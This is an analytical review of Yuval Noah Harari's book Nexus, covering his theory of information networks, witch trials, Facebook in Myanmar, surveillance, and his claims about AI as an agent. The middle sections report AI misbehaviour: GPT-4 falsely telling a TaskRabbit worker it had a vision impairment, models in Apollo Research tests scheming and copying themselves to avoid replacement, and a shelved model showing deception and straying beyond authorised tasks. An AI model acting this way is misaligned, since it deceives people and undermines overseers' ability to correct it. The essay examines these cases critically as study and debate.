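# Nexus (2024): Yuval Noah Harari's book on information networks and AI

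## Harari's path to the book and its theory of information

In September 2024 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published *Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI*. The first part is a history of how large numbers of people have acted together, through stories, documents, churches, states and other means. The rest is about computers, which Harari regards as new members of these networks, and how they may affect democracies and dictatorships. His main thesis is that people gain enormous power by building large networks of cooperation, and that the way they build these networks inclines them to use the power unwisely. His claims about AI depend on an unusual account of what information is.

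### From medieval warfare to AI

Harari earned his doctorate at Oxford and then lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, at first as a specialist in medieval military history. *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014, made him famous. It sold over 25 million copies, according to *The Doom Nexus*, a hostile review by the historian Niall Ferguson (2025). In *Sapiens*, Harari argued that people cooperate by believing in things they have made up, such as gods, nations and money. *Homo Deus* (2016) extended the argument to computing. *Nexus* restates that book's warning that once people see everything as flows of information, human feelings and desires become targets for hacking and manipulation.

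That computing ran on algorithms, step-by-step procedures for turning data into a result or a decision. In 2023 Harari turned to the large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and writes its own. That March he published an essay in the New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the way companies design social media, asking world leaders to buy time. In April, in the Economist, he described language as the operating system of human civilisation, which AI could now hack. In September, at the CogX festival in London, he called AI alien, meaning that it processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans. *Nexus* followed a year later. The book covers the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want and not just the goal its makers set, and presents AI as the first technology that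 is an agent rather than a tool. Sapienship, the company Harari founded with his husband Itzik Yahav, helped promote the book.

### The naive view of information

Harari begins with two fables. Phaethon borrows the sun god's chariot and nearly burns the earth. Goethe's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. In both, one person's pride causes the disaster. Harari thinks this misplaces the fault, because nobody becomes powerful alone. When a society of mostly decent people does something monstrous, he looks for the cause in the information that connected them.

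People overlook this, he argues, because they hold what he calls the naive view of information, which says that enough information leads to truth, that truth leads to both power and wisdom, and that more information is the cure for mistakes and lies. On this view, one doctor with one patient may misjudge the cause of an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients probably will not, and if they conspire to hide what they find, journalists with access to the data will expose them. The view even extends to values, so that racists are people who have not yet learned enough biology and history. Harari finds it in Ronald Reagan's 1989 prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and in Google's mission to organise the world's information. He admits that the view is subtler than his few paragraphs make it, and a reader may wonder whether anyone ever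 held it in so simple a form. But in a comment at the front of the paperback, Bill Gates counts himself among those who saw more information as always a good thing, and says that Harari was right and he was wrong.

The naive view is sometimes correct, and Harari gives a good example. Around 1797, when Goethe wrote his poem, only about half of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020 the share was 99.5 per cent, and nobody could have achieved that without collecting and sharing masses of medical data. But Harari denies that such progress happens by itself.

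Harari gives his reasons most plainly in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema. He argues that truth takes more work than fiction. A historian who wants to write something true about the Roman Empire spends ten years studying Latin, Greek and ancient inscriptions, and then has to ask whether the inscription by Augustus is propaganda. Anyone can write something false by putting down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated, while a fiction can be as simple as its author likes. And truth is often painful. He says an Israeli politician who told voters the whole truth about the conflict with the Palestinians would certainly lose. So if people merely flood the world with information, fiction will prevail over truth unless institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts do the work of finding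 the truth.

This argument about costs and tastes is plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect is. An obvious objection is that people who act on false beliefs tend to fail. Harari knows this objection, and in Audible's *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment*, he calls it naive to expect information to grow more truthful over time just because truth confers power. His answer depends on what he thinks information does.

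### Information as connection

Harari defines truth as an accurate representation of certain aspects of reality. A spy who reports ten thousand Ottoman soldiers in Gaza tells the truth if there are ten thousand, even though the number leaves out how many are raw recruits. He holds that there is one reality and that people with different beliefs cannot have contradictory truths. He defines information, by contrast, as whatever connects different points into a network, whether or not it represents anything.

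Astrology is an early example of information that has influenced people regardless of its accuracy. Roman emperors consulted astrologers before making decisions, and Myanmar's junta allegedly moved the country's capital in 2005 on astrological advice. Music keeps soldiers in step without being true or false. DNA connects trillions of cells, though zebra DNA contains no representation of a lion. The Bible is wrong about the origin of peoples and the cause of epidemics, but it has still connected billions of people in religious networks. Accurate representation can connect people as well. Some 600 million people watched accurate television pictures of the moon landing, though videos claiming that it never happened also bring people together.

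Harari's claim that most information is not truth is less of a discovery than it looks. He counts melodies and DNA as information, and most information in that broad sense can't be true or false. The claim therefore doesn't show whether a search engine or a newspaper misleads people. To argue against Silicon Valley, Harari needs the narrower claim that false statements about the world crowd out true ones because they are easier to produce. His argument about how hard it is to produce true statements supports this, but his zebra example does not.

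He rejects the opposite view just as firmly. This view, which he calls populist, is that information is only a weapon and power is the only reality. He traces it from Marx through Michel Foucault to the supporters of Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, and asks why anyone who believes it should trust the populists.

### Stories, documents and order

Stories were the first information technology. Chimpanzee communities usually have 20 to 60 members because only personal acquaintance holds them together, and Harari thinks Neanderthal bands were of similar size. About seventy thousand years ago, bands of *Homo sapiens* began to cooperate with one another, which he credits to a new ability to tell and believe fictional stories. People who know the same story can cooperate without knowing each other, and any number of people can know it. Even devotion to a leader works this way. When Stalin's son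 Vasily protested that he was a Stalin too, his father answered that neither of them was Stalin, and that Stalin was what people saw in the newspapers and the portraits.

Harari rightly qualifies this account of prehistory with "apparently", because the evidence he cites shows cooperation but doesn't preserve any stories. That evidence is trade between bands, shared artistic traditions and the rapid spread out of Africa.

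Stories also bring things into existence. Some facts are objective. Sarah Aaronsohn, who ran a Jewish spy ring for the British in Ottoman Palestine, died of gunshot wounds on 9 October 1917, whatever anyone believes. Others are subjective, such as the admiration many Israelis feel for her. Laws, gods and currencies belong to a third category, which Harari calls intersubjective reality, and exist because many people believe in them together. *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he writes that such things are extremely powerful inside a given network and meaningless outside it.

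Documents came next. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review in an American libertarian magazine, summarises this stage fairly: tablets that tallied grain harvests fuelled the rise of centralised governments, and later the printing press and radio made both large democracies and totalitarian regimes possible. Documents need officials to keep them, so every large network comes to depend on both mythmakers and bureaucrats, whose aims tend to conflict. The Christian Church, for example, needed the stories of the Bible and the clerks who selected, edited and distributed them.

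All this serves what Harari calls order, the cohesion that lets large numbers of people act together. In *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*, a talk for the website Big Think, and again with Gardels, Harari explains how order and truth are related by asking what it takes to build an atom bomb. A physicist must know that E = mc², because a bomb built on false physics does not explode. But even the most brilliant physicist cannot build one alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to design the reactor and the centrifuges, and farmers to feed everyone. Somebody has to unite these millions of people behind the project with a story, and the story depends much less on facts than the bomb does. Harari says this is why the people who understand order usually direct the people who merely know the truth. For example, nuclear physicists in Iran answer to experts in Shiite theology,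 and those in the Soviet Union answered to communist ideologues.

The example shows that knowledge is useless without cooperation. It is weaker evidence that fiction must supply the cooperation, since a miner may dig for wages and a farmer may never hear of the bomb. Harari could answer that wages consist of money and that money is intersubjective. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "fiction", because someone who believes that a banknote will buy bread is right, unlike someone who believed Nazi doctrine about race. A network held together by conventions that everybody recognises as conventions maintains order without sacrificing truth, so order and truth seriously conflict only where the binding story makes false claims about the world. Harari gives many examples of such stories, but he sometimes writes, wrongly, as if every large society depended on one.

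### Self-correcting mechanisms

If networks tend to prefer order, they need self-correcting mechanisms to counter that tendency. These are rules or institutions by which a network finds and repairs its own errors, and Harari's examples include independent courts and peer-reviewed journals. He contrasts science with churches that claim an infallible text. Such a church has no good way to revise a passage that turns out to be wrong, whereas a scientific discipline expects to find mistakes in its own literature, and its journals publish the papers that expose them.

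Harari acknowledges that strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within. He considers the Catholic Church, whose mechanisms are weak, perhaps the most successful institution in history, and suggests that this weakness may have helped it.

Harari uses the same ideas to distinguish political systems. A dictatorship is a centralised information network, in which all information flows to one hub and all orders come from it. A democracy is a distributed network, in which companies, associations and private people make most decisions for themselves and much of the information never passes through the capital. A democracy also keeps strong self-correcting mechanisms, of which elections are only one. As Harari told Gardels, a government that controls the courts and the media can still hold elections every four years and win each with 90 per cent of the vote. In his account,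 the Soviet economy failed because the people at the centre could not process so much information fast enough and had no mechanism for correcting the bad decisions that followed. AI might remove the limit on processing, a possibility Harari discusses later in the book.

A network can be distributed, though, and still correct nothing. One of Harari's own historical cases shows it.

### Printing and the witch trials

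Harari argues that early printing spread witch-hunting manuals before it helped science. He is answering believers in information technology, who like to cite the printing press. He quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who credits it with starting a virtuous circle of literacy, wealth and democracy. The most influential witch-hunting manual, the *Malleus maleficarum* by the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, appeared in 1487. It combined a theory that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy with practical advice on how to interrogate and convict them. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

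The first half of the claim can be tested. Historical records show when each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held its first witch trial, if it ever did; about a quarter held at least one. Records of early printing list 28 editions of the *Malleus*, from nine cities, up to 1650. A statistical model that follows each city year by year shows that a first trial became more likely after a run of new editions, allowing for trials nearby, the city's place in the trade network, religious battles, the weather and the form of local government. A rise from the average of about one edition in the preceding ten years to just under three was associated with odds of a first trial about 30 per cent higher. The link appears over ten years but not over five, as one would expect if magistrates needed time to read the book and talk about it. Printers don't seem to have simply been meeting local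 demand for persecution, since only five of the nine printing cities held trials themselves.

This partly supports Harari. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that rose and fell over the same decades could explain part of the result. Distance from the place of printing would have been stronger evidence, but it made no difference. The example of other cities seems to have mattered more than print. Cities were more likely to begin witch trials when their neighbours had begun them, and those with close ties to other well-connected trading cities had odds many times higher. The idea of the satanic witch was also older than the press, which spread it beyond a small circle of theologians and inquisitors. The trial records provide no evidence on whether science had to wait.

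They do bear on the rest of his theory. The Empire was a very distributed network, and persecution passed from city to city with no order from the centre. Free and imperial cities, the most independent, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials that other cities had. (Membership of the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns, was associated with 82 per cent lower odds, so independence alone doesn't explain the pattern.) Learned approval gave no protection either. Kramer issued his book with a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne. The Empire had many channels and respected experts, but no reliable way to discover that an accusation was false. That fits what Harari says about weak self-correcting mechanisms, but fits less well with any hope that decentralisation will correct such errors.

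### Objections to the history

Kramer's theologians are also awkward for Harari's description of science. According to Reason's reviewer, Harari defines science by its "curation institutions", which reward scepticism and innovation over conformity. The reviewer objects that a faculty of moral philosophers fits this description but makes no objective progress. A biology department differs, the reviewer argues, because it practises open inquiry and insists on settling disputes with empirical evidence. This criticism of the definition seems right. Harari partly answers it by tying truth to accurate representation, and by explaining that science needs institutions because nobody relying on "my own research" can collect climate data from the whole world and from past centuries. But the need for institutions does not explain why some of them converge on the truth.

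The reviewer's other example is the fall of the Roman Republic. Harari dwells on the lack of an adequate information network and leaves out thwarted land reform and political brinkmanship. *Reason* argues that good communications even helped to end the Republic. During nine years of war in Gaul, Julius Caesar kept himself known in Rome with his *Commentaries*, which he wrote quickly and sent home, probably for recital to large audiences. The objection about omissions is sound, but the one about Caesar is weaker, because his reports travelled one way, from a general to a crowd, and Harari's theory also holds that such a network suits a dictator. Harari also softens his claim when pressed. The reviewer notes that in places he claims only that Rome's information infrastructure could not have supported a mass democracy across the whole empire, and he told Gardels that the truth about Rome's fall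 is very complicated and involves many factors.

Justin Smith-Ruiu, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the Washington Post in September 2024, criticised the idea that a network's success depends on its story rather than its truth. Harari's considered position is milder. He told Gardels that a society which ignores reality completely will collapse, and that order matters more than truth "in most cases". He does not say how many cases he means or how much truth a society can do without.

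Ferguson gives the harshest verdict. He calls Harari a historian turned prophet, says that his alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship", and thinks that doom-mongering explains the sales. He also accuses Harari of repeating himself, describing *Homo Deus* as essentially *Sapiens* with less history and more prophecy. Harari more or less admits the repetition, since he opens his chapter on stories by announcing a recap of the earlier books. He responds to the charge of prophecy by saying that history is not deterministic, and that he describes the worst outcomes so that people can prevent them.

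The charge of shallowness is harder to settle. The paperback has seventy pages of notes, yet some of its sentences are careless. Harari asks why most Germans, who were not psychopaths, voted for Hitler in 1933, but the Nazi party won only about 44 per cent of the vote that March. Elsewhere he is more careful than a hurried reader will notice. His first chapter opens with Cher Ami, the wounded carrier pigeon whose message is supposed to have saved an American battalion from its own artillery in 1918. In the second chapter he reports that the historian Frank Blazich checked the military records in 2021 and found that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived. Blazich also found no proof that the bird was Cher Ami. Harari uses the correction to show how a good story prevails over the facts, but the first chapter still states, in his own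 voice, that the message helped to save hundreds of men.

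## AI as a non-human agent: the book's case and what has been found since

In the first part of *Nexus*, people make all the decisions. A clay tablet can record a debt, but a clerk has to read the tablet and a court has to enforce the debt. Likewise, printers chose to print Kramer's manual. Harari argues that computers are the first non-human members of an information network that can make decisions and produce ideas themselves, so one computer can act on another's output with no person in between.

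Harari told Gardels that the owner of a printing press decides what to print, and the owner of an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb. An AI, he said, can begin to make those choices itself, and eventually decide which new AIs to develop. He added that people cannot foresee everything an AI will do because it processes information differently from humans.

Harari's argument that AI is an agent requires it to be intelligent but not conscious. In *Nexus* he defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals, and consciousness as the ability to feel pain, love or fear. In his sense, a bank's software makes a decision when it turns down a loan, even if it has no desires.

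Harari thinks AI gains power as a bureaucrat inside banks, media and armies, not through a robot rebellion. He asked Gardels to imagine the best tax lawyer in the United States alone on the savannah, where she is weaker than any lion. Inside the American legal system, he argued, she is more powerful than all the lions in the world because she knows how to use that system. He doubts that anyone could shut AI down once it is in this position, since nobody can shut down every hospital, school and army that has come to depend on it.

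The hardest case Harari discussed with Gardels was Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. Everyone he had consulted agreed that AI sped up the search and that people did the shooting. They disagreed about whether analysts checked the software's choices or just passed them on, and Harari said he was not sure whom to believe. His thesis depends on this kind of detail. The software remains close to a tool if an analyst has the time and authority to reject its recommendations, but if she signs off on each one in seconds, the software is in effect making the decision.

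### Engagement algorithms and Myanmar

Harari's main historical example is Facebook in Myanmar. The Rohingya are a Muslim minority in a mostly Buddhist country. In 2016 and 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, the army and its allies killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Harari blames the soldiers and extremists such as the monk Wirathu, but also the engagement algorithm that selected what Facebook's users saw. He compares the algorithm to a newspaper editor and argues that it could have recommended cooking lessons or sermons on compassion but spread hatred instead. He therefore partly blames the ethnic cleansing on decisions by a non-human intelligence.

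An engagement algorithm can produce this result without any instruction about hatred. Suppose a platform shows two videos to the same hundred people and counts the minutes they watch. All hundred watch a cooking lesson for five minutes, for a total of 500 minutes. The other video accuses a minority of plotting murder. Eighty people close it after one minute, but twenty watch it and its sequels for forty minutes, for a total of 80 + 800 = 880. Software that maximises the total will recommend the accusation to everyone, even though most viewers rejected it. If the software can identify the twenty, it can raise the total to 800 + 400 = 1,200 minutes by showing the lesson to everyone else and the accusation to the people most receptive to it.

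This supports what Harari told Gardels, that nobody at Facebook ordered the software to spread outrage. But it also shows how much people had already decided by choosing how to score the videos. If the company subtracted ten minutes for every viewer who closed a video at once, the accusation would score 80 and the lesson 500.

In 2018, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar held the army chiefly responsible and called for its top generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate and called the company's response slow and ineffective. It also asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. These findings mostly concern people who posted hatred and a company that failed to remove it.

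Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which drew on leaked company documents. It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. It also found that Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar in 2014. The evidence about the algorithm itself is less direct. In a 2016 presentation, a Facebook researcher attributed 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendations, but she was discussing Germany. Another internal document does concern Myanmar, but it dates from 2020, three years after the worst killings. It shows that more than 70 per cent of the views of one video of Wirathu came from people to whom the software had suggested it after a different video.

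Neither investigation measured how much of the violence would have happened anyway. The army had driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, before Facebook existed. The evidence supports the claim that the algorithm brought hateful posts written by people to a wider audience during a campaign that people planned. The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* complains that the book builds those futures on AI's "apparent role" in the massacres. That is a fair criticism of how far the book extrapolates, though there is evidence for the amplification itself.

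### The CAPTCHA test

Harari's second, more recent example, which he has also described on television, is a test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (Harari, 2024) describes how OpenAI ran the test with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. GPT-4 had to get past CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, but could not read them. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a theory of mind, the ability to see how things look to someone else.

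In April 2026 Amanda Gefter compared this story with the Center's transcripts, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*

| | Harari's essay | The transcripts, according to Quanta Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing TaskRabbit | GPT-4 went to the site | Researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone and that it had a TaskRabbit account |
| Name and money | Not mentioned | Researchers supplied the name "Mary Brown" and a credit card |
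| Help along the way | Experimenters asked GPT-4 to reason out loud | Researchers also dealt with the site on its behalf and, when it lost track, reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs |
| The excuse | GPT-4 made it up | GPT-4 made it up |

Gefter had to revise her own account too. On 14 April the magazine corrected its description of how the researchers had guided the model.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post by a non-specialist, adds details from the six-page log. The original task was to get someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, and GPT-4 did this without anyone asking whether it was a robot. The question came later, after GPT-4 had tried to check the login details and run into two more CAPTCHAs. The worker solved them, but the page timed out before GPT-4 could log in.

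So Harari is wrong about the initiative, since people chose the method and supplied the false identity, but he is right about the lie, which nobody dictated. Gefter replies that a chatbot produces likely strings of words, and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman named Mary Brown to need help with a CAPTCHA. That may explain how GPT-4 produced the excuse, but the worker was still deceived. And in the reasoning Harari quotes, GPT-4 had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

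OpenAI had published nearly the same misleading story before Harari did. Its system card, a document describing the model's training and failures, left out the prompts and the interventions. Gefter suspects that frightening stories are good advertising. Still, Harari might have checked the records, since he uses the pigeon Cher Ami to show how a good story prevails over them.

### Lying and the will to survive

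Harari spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) summarises his familiar argument that AI is an agent that can learn, decide and create. He went further in remarks that Gefter quotes, saying that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years show that AI agents can acquire the will to survive and have already learned to lie.

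Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar claim in London in July 2025. He said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when researchers were going to replace it, and that it really did not want to be shut down. Gefter looked at transcripts of such an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email that announced its replacement and explained how it might copy itself.

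When Gefter put this to Hinton, he answered that an agent does not need to be told to survive, because any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Gefter that this is an old argument based on a mistaken view of intelligence. A person sent for a cup of coffee, she said, does not start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them.

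The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long used the same errand to argue the opposite, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Both points can be true, because an agent with a task has some reason to avoid being switched off, but the strength of that reason depends on what else it has learned to care about, such as obeying the person who wants to switch it off. Hinton's argument is a reason to test for such behaviour without assuming, given Mitchell's argument, that it will occur.

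Gefter also consulted the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that a system would truly care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it must constantly keep from falling apart. A language model's answers do not sustain its existence in this way. This is a serious argument against thinking that today's models have a will to survive, but it is less reassuring about how they behave. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only playing a role.

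The claim about deception has better evidence. Apollo Research, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), reported rare cases in which models schemed when researchers gave them a goal without telling them to pursue it at all costs. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Neither these findings nor the thesis of *Nexus* requires AI to have a will to survive. Harari weakened a defensible claim at Davos by adding one that his evidence does not support.

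### Move 37 and alien thought

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be very strong. The program had calculated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. In *Nexus*, Harari presents the move as a sign that AI can think in ways people have missed for centuries. He used the example again in a July 2026 interview for El País, saying that AlphaGo had won by inventing a new way to play (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*).

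The move was new, but AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. Rarity alone does not prove an alien mind, because Lee won the fourth game after playing a move to which the program had also given odds of about one in ten thousand.

A better test is whether people can learn what such programs have found. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions illustrating these ideas, showed them AlphaZero's moves and tested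 them on new positions. All four improved, but the sample is tiny and each player was compared only with their own earlier score.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. Players made better and more original moves after superhuman Go programs appeared.

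The word "alien" therefore needs to be split into separate senses, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) does. A system may have abilities that differ from ours or exceed them, have goals that diverge from ours but that we can describe, or produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can understand once they see them. Move 37 is alien in the last sense.

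In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. An expert who can recognise a construction as new can presumably come to understand it.

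Pierucci and colleagues are mainly interested in a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue that many such distinctions are possible, because a network with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of sorting them into two groups. Ten states allow 1,024 groupings, and a real model allows vastly more than anyone could usefully describe. Most of these would be noise, and they leave open whether any model has concepts of this kind. To find one, researchers would have to locate a stable pattern inside a model that every human label fits badly, and show that altering it reliably changes the model's behaviour. Researchers might easily miss such patterns, because they usually search for concepts they can already name.

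Harari's claim that AI processes information unlike people does not depend on this stronger sense. A bank customer may be unable to find out why software refused her a loan even if it used only ordinary concepts. But the chess and Go studies are evidence against the idea that what AI finds must remain beyond human understanding.

### How AI researchers responded

Few AI researchers reviewed *Nexus* at length. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called it "masterful and provocative" in a comment the publisher uses to promote it. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) agrees with Harari that AI need not resemble human intelligence just because humans made it, and argues against grading it on a human scale. *Review of "Nexus"* (Konch, 2025), published in the journal AI & Society, describes the book as a sweeping analysis that ends in a critique of algorithmic governance.

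The most technical criticism of *Nexus* came in an essay in The Hedgehog Review, a journal of culture published at the University of Virginia. Harari had written that today's chess programs learn only from the basic rules. The essay objected that Stockfish, the most successful of them, contains several human strategies. It also covered *Genesis* by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and *AI Snake Oil* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the only one of the four books it admired. Programmers argued about the essay on Hacker News in *An untidy history of AI across four books* (2025).

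One commenter on Hacker News replied that this had not been true since 2023. That is right about how Stockfish evaluates positions, because its developers removed the last hand-written evaluation rules that year and now rely on a neural network. But they still design much of its move search by hand. Harari's sentence fits AlphaZero but is too sweeping about chess programs in general.

The essay argues more broadly that engineers build the whole framework that defines a program's problems and solutions. This matters for Harari's argument because AlphaGo never chose to play Go or to count winning as success, just as Facebook's software did not choose to count minutes. The commenter answered that modern AI succeeds by leaving as much as possible to learning. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about which part should be called a "decision".

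### Machines or companies

Two rival positions hold that something other than the AI makes the decisions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. The four, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with a huge amount of human writing.

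This is close to Harari's own account of documents and officials, and it makes AI look less new. Nobody decides the price of wheat, and a bureaucracy can reach a result that none of its officials intended. Harari can answer that a person takes every step in those older systems, whereas a language model can carry out a series of steps alone. That answer has become stronger as companies have given models longer tasks and access to other software, but it is at least as much about how people use the models as about the models themselves.

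Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI will transform society, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades because organisations change slowly. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think people can do so without a breakthrough in alignment. Better models alone do not refute this view. Narayanan wrote on Hacker News that none of the claims in *AI Snake Oil* depends on AI staying unable to do what people can do. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports both sides. The model strayed outside its authorised tasks, which is more like the behaviour of Harari's agent than of a tool such as a knife, but a company noticed and held it back.

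Harari's emphasis on machines can also hide the people who profit from them. The journalist Killian Fox objected that *Nexus* hardly mentions capitalism. This omission matters in the Myanmar chapter because Facebook sold advertising, so it made money from the time users spent on it, which its software maximised. Mitchell, citing the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, made a related point when she told Gefter that the closest thing to an AI pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences is a large corporation pursuing value for its shareholders.

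Harari has since partly answered this in an interview in Lisbon in the summer of 2026, where he spoke unusually bluntly about the companies. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* ("When capitalism and humanity part ways", 2026) introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. A Spanish version, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abe, 2026), takes its title from his remark that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to these companies.

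Harari's own comparison of algorithms with bureaucrats also suggests that calling an algorithm an agent need not excuse the company that set its goal, ignored warnings about it and kept the revenue. An official who refuses a permit makes a real decision, but the ministry still has to answer for it.

In October 2026, however, Harari again explained the companies' conduct mainly by their beliefs. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that people are still in control and urged them to use existing AI in medicine and transport without racing to superintelligence. He called that race "ideological, almost religious". Some of the people running it may well be believers, but they also have investors and competitors, which *Nexus* discusses much less.

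## Dictatorship, democracy and regulation: the book's warnings and what has happened since

Governments can also hand decisions to software, and Harari thinks dictators may do so most recklessly. In *Nexus*, he writes that they are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", but he first explains why AI might help them.

### More data at the centre

Harari told Gardels that AI may solve the data overload he blames for the Soviet Union's economic failure, because an AI improves with more data. Central control, which failed in the twentieth century, might therefore work in the twenty-first. He called this a "prominent hypothesis" and said that not everybody agrees with it.

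The same reasoning applies to watching people. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview for the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari says that the Securitate, Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height. If an agent works 40 of the week's 168 hours, watching one person around the clock takes more than four agents, so the whole force could have shadowed fewer than 10,000 of about 20 million Romanians. In the 1970s one agent sat silently beside the computer scientist Gheorghe Iosifescu day after day, but, as Harari points out, he could not follow Iosifescu everywhere the way a smartphone can.

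Harari's present-day example is Iran, where women must cover their hair in public. He told Spotmedia that cameras recognise an unveiled woman even in her own car and that the state punishes her immediately, for example by confiscating the car. The book describes a threatening text message sent to her within seconds, "with no time for any human to review and authorize the procedure" (quoted in the Australian Book Review).

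A UN fact-finding mission described a less automatic system in March 2025. Police and approved members of the public could report a car's number plate through an app called Nazer, which then sent the owner a warning. Iran also uses facial recognition, but this part of the system resembles the Securitate's network of informers, with reports processed faster. It did not secure obedience, as many women in Tehran were going out bareheaded by late 2025, and the authorities had held back a stricter veiling law.

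The best evidence that AI does strengthen a dictatorship comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To find out whether it worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brings protesters onto the streets, and found that it led to less unrest where the authorities had bought more of the technology. Repression also helped the industry, as the companies that won contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years.

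That study measured protests, and a government can be good at preventing protests and still be bad at running an economy.

### Errors that nobody reports

Harari's main objection to what he calls "Leninist AI" is that it will make terrible mistakes that the regime will have no mechanism to correct. He contrasts the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Soviet officials suppressed the news from Chernobyl and made the disaster worse. After Three Mile Island, the press and several independent institutions spread the news quickly, and others could learn from the accident.

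Faster computers do not solve this problem, because more data cancels out random errors but not errors that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose a thousand districts each harvest 80 tonnes of grain, but frightened officials report 100. Software that averages the reports will arrive at 100, and another thousand such reports will only make the wrong figure look more certain. Satellite pictures of the fields would help because they don't depend on the officials, but they can't show what people think of the government.

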